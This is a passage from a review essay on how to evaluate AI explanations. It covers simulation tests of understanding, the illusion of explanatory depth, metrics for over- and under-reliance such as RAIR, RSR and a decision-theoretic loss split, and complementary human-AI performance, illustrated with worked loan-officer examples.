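- Anchor, a short rule that makes the model's output very likely to stay the same as long as the rule applies.
- Prototype, the stored example most similar to the case.
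- Decision Boundary, a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- A composite of the other four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, and Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, each with a margin of error of about 9. No other result was statistically significant. The composite, which gave students the most information, improved their predictions on the income task by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, dividing the same answers once by task and once by type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty would look significant even if no explanation had any effect. The two positive findings are therefore tentative, and Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result with an image model, where highlighting the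 important parts of a picture didn't help people predict the model's answers.

In one failure, the model had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. Students then had to predict the rating of an edited review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The condition no longer held, so students could not use the explanation to predict the new rating. Only seven of the 13 answers that students gave after seeing explanations of any kind were right.

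Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied how a model was presented instead of adding explanations. In four experiments, 3,800 lay participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model, which was a simple formula. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Half of each group could see the weights, and for the other half the model was a black box. All four groups got the same predictions, so only the presentation could account for a difference between them.

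Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Their simulation error was the absolute difference |m − u|, where m is the model's predicted price and u is the guess. If the model predicted $1.2 million and a participant guessed $900,000, the error was $300,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula with its weights had the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights had larger errors than people who saw no weights, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

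Participants who understood the model better did not catch its mistakes more often. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. They could know exactly how much each bathroom added and still not notice that three was too many for a one-bedroom apartment. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

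A more recent study reports better results for understanding, but they depend on what counts as understanding. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices. One group got no explanation, and a second got SHAP scores. A third got point counterfactuals, which show one changed version of the house that the model would price €50,000 lower. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of one value.

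In the first block of 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and the explanation before they estimated the true price. People with intervals came significantly closer to the true price than people without explanations, which Röber and colleagues call an improvement in model understanding. But participants could also do better by moving their estimates towards the AI's price. In the last part of the study, they did tend to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. The second block was a proper simulation test, in which participants saw only the house and guessed the AI's price. The four groups did not differ significantly. Everyone saw the AI's actual price after each guess, and learning from this feedback may have hidden a small effect. The experiment still gives no evidence that intervals help people predict the model. The differences between the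 three kinds of explanation were not significant either, so the experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that intervals beat the other two.

### When a model explains itself

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these are easy to test in the same way. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was accurate about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to predict GPT-4's second answer incorrectly.

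To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it didn't. They then calculated two scores:

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's actual answer / questions with an implied answer

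generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If an explanation implies an answer to six of the ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is also needed because a very narrow explanation could have high precision while helping the reader predict almost nothing else.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranged from 77% to 84%. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. It had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, although the raters agreed with one another to a fair degree (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make it more predictable.

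Open-ended tasks need a looser standard. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes news summaries and explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that a summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict its wording.

Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the answers without an explanation, so their 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Hong and Roth (2026) added that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4, a model from 2023), then predicted its answer to a changed question, first without the robot's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14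 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The small gain also depended on how the researchers changed the question. It was six points when they added background facts, but two of the three sets of questions written by language models showed no gain or a small loss. When the change reversed an assumption in the original question, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation (40%, up from 36% without it). Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but a two-point gain among 28 volunteers is weak support. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, with little gain in accuracy to justify it.

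### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have studied this kind of unearned confidence since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on it and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding again along the way, and their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

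One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the two are easy to confuse in English. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. The first item of the satisfaction scale, on knowing how the tool works, has the same ambiguity, so an officer who knows only which button to press and how to read the bar chart can honestly agree with it.

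Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI. They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of single predictions and observed how they formed a picture of the whole model. Forty people took part in moderated sessions, and 107 crowd workers did the study on their own. Participants felt they understood the model less once the researchers examined their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as AI systems supply more answers, since people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

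The illusion shows that people overrate their understanding on average. Ratings could still be useful for comparing explanations, because if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the better explanation would still get the higher rating. Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings track understanding by asking their students how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. They found no evidence that students who gave higher ratings predicted the model better. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest link is still possible. But a researcher who picks the explanation with the best ratings can't count on having picked the one that people understand best. Asking for ratings after a prediction task, when people have found out what they don't know, is probably better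 than asking before it.

### Language models in place of people

Simulation tests with people are slow because every explanation needs several changed questions and each question needs several annotators. Many researchers now let a language model make the predictions instead. Chen and colleagues tested this substitution using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50), while GPT-3 did much worse (0.34). However, the instructions required people to judge what an explanation logically implies, and people who are trying to guess what a robot will do may reason differently.

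Hong and Roth's participants were guessing, and the language model simulating them matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Explanations also raised the simulated users' average accuracy by about 31 points for the weaker of two language models and about 15 for the stronger one, compared with two points for the human participants.

Two 2026 papers that used only simulated users reached opposite conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model it tested, explanations helped another model predict the first model's answers to changed questions, for instance about patients in a heart disease dataset. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five simulators of very different strength. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the simulators. After training,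 their explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the models named specific changes that they said would alter their answers, and these claims were often wrong.

The two papers used different material, so both results may be correct. But the second paper shows that whether an explanation counts as helpful or harmful can depend on the choice of simulator, and neither paper says where a loan officer would fall in that range. If a language model predicts better with an explanation, the explanation contains information about the explained model. People may not notice or use that information, and the volunteers in Vienna mostly did not.

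### When understanding and performance come apart

Tests of understanding can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. They recommend using more than one method, which is sensible but leaves open which result to believe when the methods conflict. For a loan officer, the prediction task seems the better guide, since she has to anticipate the model's errors and doesn't need to diagram it.

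A more serious objection is that people may not need to understand a system to work with it well, as Berry and Broadbent's 1988 experiment with the simulated industrial process suggests. Someone who cares only about lending decisions could conclude that researchers should measure the decisions and skip the mental model. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a partial version of this, in which researchers examine the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if good models go with good performance, use performance as a substitute in later studies. Twelve people are too few to establish that link, because a correlation of 0.5 in a group of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.8.

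The apartment experiments show why measuring performance alone is not enough. People estimated the strange apartment's price less accurately when they could see the model's weights. Difficulty understanding the formula did not explain this for the two-feature model, because people predicted that model's output best of all. Without the simulation test, a designer might have tried to simplify the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note that pointed out the apartment's unusual configuration, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

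## The case for watching reliance: when people follow the AI and when they should

In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model still followed it too closely when it priced an apartment far too high. A loan officer can make the same mistake. If the model wrongly flags an applicant as a likely defaulter and the officer follows it, someone who would have repaid is denied a loan. If the model is right and the officer overrules it, the bank loses money. Researchers who favour measuring reliance argue that a study should count both errors, because the harm comes from them and not from the officer's opinion of the model.

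People's own reports of trust or reliance are a poor substitute for counting how often they follow an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.43). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which trust stayed the same while reliance rose. But counting isn't enough, because researchers also have to establish when people should have followed the AI.

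### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Researchers in explainable AI often give higher trust as the purpose of explanations. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, object that trust is only worth pursuing when it is warranted. They use "contract" for a particular thing that people count on a system to do, such as predicting loan defaults correctly or treating applicants of different races alike. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can fulfil that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust.

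An officer who trusts a model because its screen looks professional may have the right level of trust, since a company with a large budget can pay for both a polished screen and an accurate model, and the two often go together. But her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust a worse model just as much if the company put it behind the same screen. Nobody will notice this problem until the model changes.

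Trusting a system more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less than it deserves leads to disuse, so an explanation can succeed by making people distrust a system. Jacovi and colleagues also describe a model that is right only half the time overall, no better than chance, but is right more often for some groups of applicants than others. An officer who sees only the model's predictions cannot make use of it. If an explanation shows her which groups the model handles well, she can follow its predictions for those groups and ignore the rest. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, rather than believing it is accurate on average.

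To measure warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose recording how much people trust a system, making the system worse or better (or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and then recording their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Researchers could test reliance the same way, by checking whether people follow a degraded model less often. In both tests, participants need to have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues think asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, since no bad outcome depends on the answer.

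### One answer or two

Researchers usually measure reliance with one of two protocols. In the one-step protocol, a person sees the case, the AI's advice and any explanation together and answers once. In the two-step protocol, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and answers again. Psychologists developed the two-step version to study how people take advice. They call it the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who decides.

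*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version of this design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they gave a second prediction and confidence rating.

The one-step protocol is closer to how a bank would use its model, since the mark would probably be on the screen when the officer opens the file. But when she and the model give the same answer, the researcher can't tell whether she followed the model or would have said the same without it. Most researchers use two or more steps for this reason, although the protocol is less natural. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies from 2020 to 2025 that measured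 appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Twenty used two or more steps and four used one, with some using both. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, most of them crowd workers.

### Counting what people do with the advice

Suppose the bank asks an officer to predict whether the borrower repaid each of 100 old loans whose outcomes the bank knows. She and the model are both right about 58 loans and both wrong about 8. Only she is right about 12, and only the model is right about 22. She therefore scores 70 alone, and the model scores 80. Since the answers are yes or no, they disagree only about the 34 loans that just one of them gets right.

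She then sees the model's advice and answers again. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she never changes an answer the model shares. The bank tries three displays of the advice on three officers who happen to have the same first answers:

- With display A, the officer switches to the model's answer in 14 of the 22 cases where only the model was right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 12 where only she was right.
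- With display B, she switches in 20 of the 22 and keeps her own answer in 2 of the 12.
- With display C, she switches in 18 of the 22 and keeps her own answer in 9 of the 12.

Two common measures show how much she went along with the model, whether or not it was right:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all cases

switch fraction = cases where she switched to the advice / cases where her first answer differed from it

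Over-reliance and under-reliance also take account of the truth:

over-reliance = wrong advice she accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice she rejected / all right advice

RAIR and RSR take account of her first answer as well. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

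RAIR = cases where she was first wrong, the advice was right and she ended up right / all cases where she was first wrong and the advice was right

RSR = cases where she was first right, the advice was wrong and she ended up right / all cases where she was first right and the advice was wrong

For the three displays the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Display A | Display B | Display C |
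| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Switch fraction | 20/34 = 0.59 | 30/34 = 0.88 | 21/34 = 0.62 |
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 0.70 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 0.10 | 2/80 = 0.03 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| RAIR | 14/22 = 0.64 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| RSR | 6/12 = 0.50 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% | 85% |
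| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.58 |

Displays A and C produce almost the same agreement and switching, but the officer with display C gets seven more loans right. Display B produces the most agreement, the least under-reliance and higher accuracy than display A, so a bank that looked only at those figures might choose it.

The last row is the reason not to. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to notice something from her readiness to say she has noticed it. Here the thing to notice is that the model is right, and the officer says so by switching to its answer:

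d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

RAIR is how often she switches to right advice, and 1 − RSR is how often she switches to wrong advice. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If she switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong, d′ is 0. She therefore tells good advice from bad about as poorly with display B as with display A. Display B only makes her follow the advice more often, which raises her score because the model is more accurate than she is. She would get the same 80% by copying every answer.

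*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result similar to display B. Adding explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of input. But people didn't override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people follow all advice a little more, appropriate reliance goes up whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

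Reducing one kind of reliance error can increase the other. Display B has a higher RAIR than display A (0.91 against 0.64) but a much lower RSR (0.17 against 0.50). *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept advice (for instance by delaying the explanation), have the opposite effect, reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would call that a success. Raees and Papangelis found 13 studies that reported over-reliance but only 8 that reported under-reliance.

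These ratios also rest on few cases. Only 34 of the 100 loans count toward RAIR or RSR, and one loan more or less changes RSR by 0.08. Researchers therefore need many cases, many participants, or a set of cases with plenty of disagreement.

### Eight outcomes and three vocabularies

If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by how researchers label these outcomes. They put ten studies under the "traditional" view, ten under the "appropriateness" view and two under the "dominance" view. The table below shows the labels and the number of loans with each outcome under displays A, B and C.

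| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Loans (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | (none) | detrimental reliance | 8, 8, 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | (none) | beneficial under-reliance | 0, 0, 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 8, 2, 4 |
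| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 14, 20, 18 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 6, 10, 3 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 6, 2, 9 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | (none) | detrimental under-reliance | 0, 0, 0 |
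| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | (none) | beneficial reliance | 58, 58, 58 |

Researchers who take the traditional view compare the AI's advice with the person's final answer and ignore what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to separate people who recognize good and bad advice from people who merely happen to agree with the AI. They count only the four outcomes in which either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. RAIR and RSR are based on these cases. Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023 to examine whether the AI leads people to better or worse decisions. They express this effect as odds ratios, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

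The vocabularies sometimes conflict. When the officer gives up a wrong answer for the model's right one, which is the main thing the bank hopes for, the switch is appropriate reliance in one vocabulary and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Someone who reads in an abstract that over-reliance went up therefore can't tell whether that is bad news.

Researchers can also use the same word for different ratios. The over-reliance of 0.70 for display A is the share of wrong advice that the officer accepted. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that became wrong because of the advice, divided by the number of first answers that disagreed with the advice. That gives 6/34, or 0.18, for the same officer on the same loans. Under-reliance rises from 0.10 to 0.24 with their definition.

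The appropriateness view seems better for finding out what the advice did. The officer made 8 of the model's 20 mistakes before she saw any advice, so her over-reliance in the traditional sense would have been 0.40 even if she had never seen it. But the cases where she and the model agree also matter when the advice comes with an explanation. If the model gives a silly reason for an answer she shares, she might realise that they are both wrong. A bad explanation might also lead her to abandon an answer they both had right. The example assumes that neither happens, and RAIR and RSR would miss both in a real study. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so few may notice a silly reason, but researchers can't check this if they leave out these cases. They could avoid much of the disagreement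 over labels by publishing the eight counts, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they prefer.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The officer with display A, for example, scores 78 where the model alone would score 80, which suggests that she should have followed it more. Yet she accepted 70% of its wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

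Their way out is to compare her with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in every case, and who always picks the better bet. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree, which in the loan example is the switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

- R∅, the rational baseline, is the score of someone who must always follow the AI or always follow the person, and picks the better of the two. In the loan example it is 80.
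- R, the rational benchmark, is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case. If she could always tell who was right, R would be 58 + 12 + 22 = 92.
- Rm, the mis-reliant benchmark, is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The gap between the ideal score and the real one then splits in two:

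reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R∅)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R∅)

The officer with display A followed the model in 20 of the 34 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 20 times would have done so only in cases where it was right, of which there were 22. She would have kept her own answer in the other 14 disagreements and got 12 of them right, so Rm = 58 + 20 + 12 = 90. The same calculation gives 84 for display B and 91 for display C.

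| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the model, out of 34 (ideal: 22) | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Rm | 90 | 84 | 91 |
| B | 78 | 80 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 2/12 = 0.17 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| Discrimination loss | 12/12 = 1.00 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

With display A, the officer follows the model slightly too rarely, but she loses most of her points by following it in the wrong cases. With display B, she loses most of them by following it too often. Her discrimination loss is smaller with display B, although she is about equally bad at telling cases apart with both displays, as measured by d′. This happens because someone who follows nearly all the advice has little room to choose the wrong cases. The discrimination loss therefore measures right answers lost, not skill at telling cases apart.

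One advantage over RAIR and RSR is that the scores can reflect how much each kind of mistake costs. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, researchers can score the answers accordingly, whereas every loan has equal weight in RAIR and RSR.

The figure of 92 is too high, though, because no one can know from a file which borrower will lose her job next year. Some of what the formula counts as discrimination loss is bad luck that even a perfect decision-maker couldn't have avoided. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark computed this way as an upper bound, and they checked their conclusions against a lower one, which they obtained by grouping similar cases.

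They reanalysed data from three earlier experiments. In one from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing the benefits of combining the two. The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this reduced their performance very little. Misjudging which of its answers to accept reduced it much more.

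If that is the main loss, telling people how far to trust the AI overall won't help much. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the AI's answers tend to be right, instead of only describing how it reached them, as LIME and SHAP do. This is close to the access to patterns that Jacovi and colleagues describe. They add that an explanation calculated from the case and the AI's output contains nothing new for an ideal decision-maker, who already has both. Such an explanation can only help people who struggle to use the information they have, as most people do.

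### When checking is worth the effort

One way to help such people is to make the advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people choose between engaging with a task and simply accepting the AI's answer by weighing the effort and benefits of each. They argue that in many earlier studies, explanations made no difference because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read them. Explanations should reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the AI much easier than working alone.

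They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. People had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. With four exits, someone guessing at random accepts only a quarter of the wrong suggestions, compared with half in a yes-or-no task, so acceptance of wrong advice is easier to interpret. Some participants also got an explanation that highlighted the AI's path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

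On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people accepted wrong suggestions at about the same rate with and without the highlighted path. On large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had correctly predicted the reduction on large mazes, but they had also expected one on medium mazes.

The other studies varied the effort and the reward. An explanation in written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace every word onto the maze. When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. Most participants in the other studies got a flat $4, so their figures may overstate how readily people accept wrong advice when something is at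 stake, which Jacovi and colleagues require of any test of trust. In the final study, people put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

With the highlighted path, people rejected the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis found that their accuracy on the large mazes also rose. But a path through a maze is an unusual explanation, because anyone can trace it to check whether the exit is right without learning anything about the AI. The loan officer's bar chart shows her that recent credit inquiries weighed heavily, but she can't use it to check whether the applicant will default. The maze studies support explanations that let people verify an answer, but they give much less reason to expect the same benefit from explanations of how a model works when nobody can check the answer on the spot.

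### What the first answer changes

The bank's officer would normally see the model's mark as soon as she opens a file. In a two-step study she has to form a view first, which may change what she does with the advice. Since 20 of the 22 reviewed studies used this protocol, this objection applies to most of the published figures for RAIR and RSR.

The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed was by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021), who asked people online to judge whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, and others made their own prediction first and then revised it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that they followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate. Their discrimination loss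 was slightly higher, so deciding first did not help them tell good advice from bad.

A two-step study will therefore probably make people's reliance look better than it would be in a bank where officers see the AI's advice from the start. One alternative is to have one group of officers judge the loans alone while a second group sees the advice at once. Nobody in the second group has to make a decision before seeing it, but the researcher can only compare the two groups' averages and can't tell which officer changed her mind about which loan.

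### Cases without an answer key

All the measures except the agreement and switch fractions require knowing which advice was right. The bank knows this only for loans it granted. Even a known outcome can be a harsh standard for a single decision. If the model is 90% likely to be right in recommending a loan, an officer who follows it has chosen well. But if the borrower then loses his job and defaults, a study will count her decision as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who in 2023 distinguished judging people by the outcome from judging them by their strategy, meaning whether the AI was more likely to be right than they were when they decided. The decision-theoretic measure is a way to judge strategy, but estimating who was more likely to be right still takes many cases with known answers.

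Some tasks allow more than accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. A person who thinks an apartment is worth $900,000 and hears $1.2 million from a model can settle on $1 million. For numerical answers like this, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's figure divided by the initial gap between the two, here one third. Guo and colleagues have not yet extended their framework to such answers. Appropriate reliance on generative AI is even harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis point out that its outputs often have no fixed right answer and can be correct to varying degrees, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for them.

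*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* covers advice on personal and moral matters, where there may be no single correct answer. If the loan officer asks a chatbot whether it is fair to refuse a family because of one missed payment, a researcher can record whether the reply changed her mind but cannot score the change as appropriate or inappropriate.

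## The case for measuring the work itself: how well people and AI perform together

A bank gives its loan officers AI explanations because it wants better lending decisions. On this view, understanding, trust and appropriate reliance matter only to the extent that they improve those decisions, so researchers should measure whether officers with explanations decide more accurately, faster or more fairly than officers without them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that substitute tests, such as having people guess the model's output, can mislead researchers about which explanation helps people decide.

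The usual target is complementary performance, in which a person with an AI does better than either alone. If H, A and T are the average scores of the person, the AI and the two together, the condition is

T > max(H, A)

A weaker condition, T > H, requires only that the AI helps the person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that most people have the stronger condition in mind, since otherwise they would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

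### Four conditions, and what a missing one hides

To test an explanation this way, a study needs four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the person with both the advice and the explanation. Many studies lack at least one. These figures, all percentages of correct answers, show why a missing condition matters. Bansal and colleagues collected the first three rows from earlier work and measured the last row themselves. The other two rows come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

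| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1 | 87.0 | 74.6 |
| Income prediction | 65 | 75 | 73 |
| Nutrition prediction | 46 | 75 | 74 |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Beer reviews | 82 | 84 | 89 |

People gained 23.5 points in the first study, but they would have gained another 12.4 by copying every AI answer. Without the AI-alone column, readers would miss that shortfall. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in all the earlier studies they listed, including one on loan defaults. Explanations brought people closer to the AI's level, but the AI alone would have done better.

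Leaving out the scores of people working alone has the opposite effect. The bird result would then look like a 17-point gain over the AI, although people working alone already scored eight points higher than the AI.

The most important comparison group for testing explanations is people who see the AI's advice without them. People who saw the advice and an explanation got 88% of the beer reviews right, six points more than people working alone. A third group, who saw the advice and the AI's confidence but no explanation, got 89%. Without that group, a researcher might have credited the explanation for the improvement.

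### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

The 88% and 89% come from Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, published in 2021, which also supplied the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Bansal's team recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering questions from the law school admission test. To leave room for complementary performance, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the law questions right.

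About 100 people worked in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first kind gave reasons for the AI's answer, as highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for a law question. The second also gave reasons for the runner-up answer. The third, which Bansal and colleagues call adaptive, added reasons for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus if their accuracy was higher than copying the AI would give.

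Every group with AI advice achieved complementary performance, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing the confidence figure. For the beer reviews, the spread of the scores implies that explaining the AI's answer changed accuracy by between about -2.5 and about +0.5 points. That range rules out a large benefit for those 50 reviews, though not for other tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations supporting the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted more of its advice either way. On the book reviews, though, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed these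 mistakes and stopped following its advice.

Improving the explanations did not significantly improve performance. People who saw phrases in the reviews that one of the researchers had highlighted by hand did not do significantly better than people who saw automatic highlights. Adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI when its confidence was low, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. To gain from doubting the AI, people also had to find the right answer themselves.

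### What the meta-analyses add

A single study may have an unlucky choice of task, so researchers pool many of them in a meta-analysis. Since one study measures accuracy and another measures errors in dollars, they convert each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

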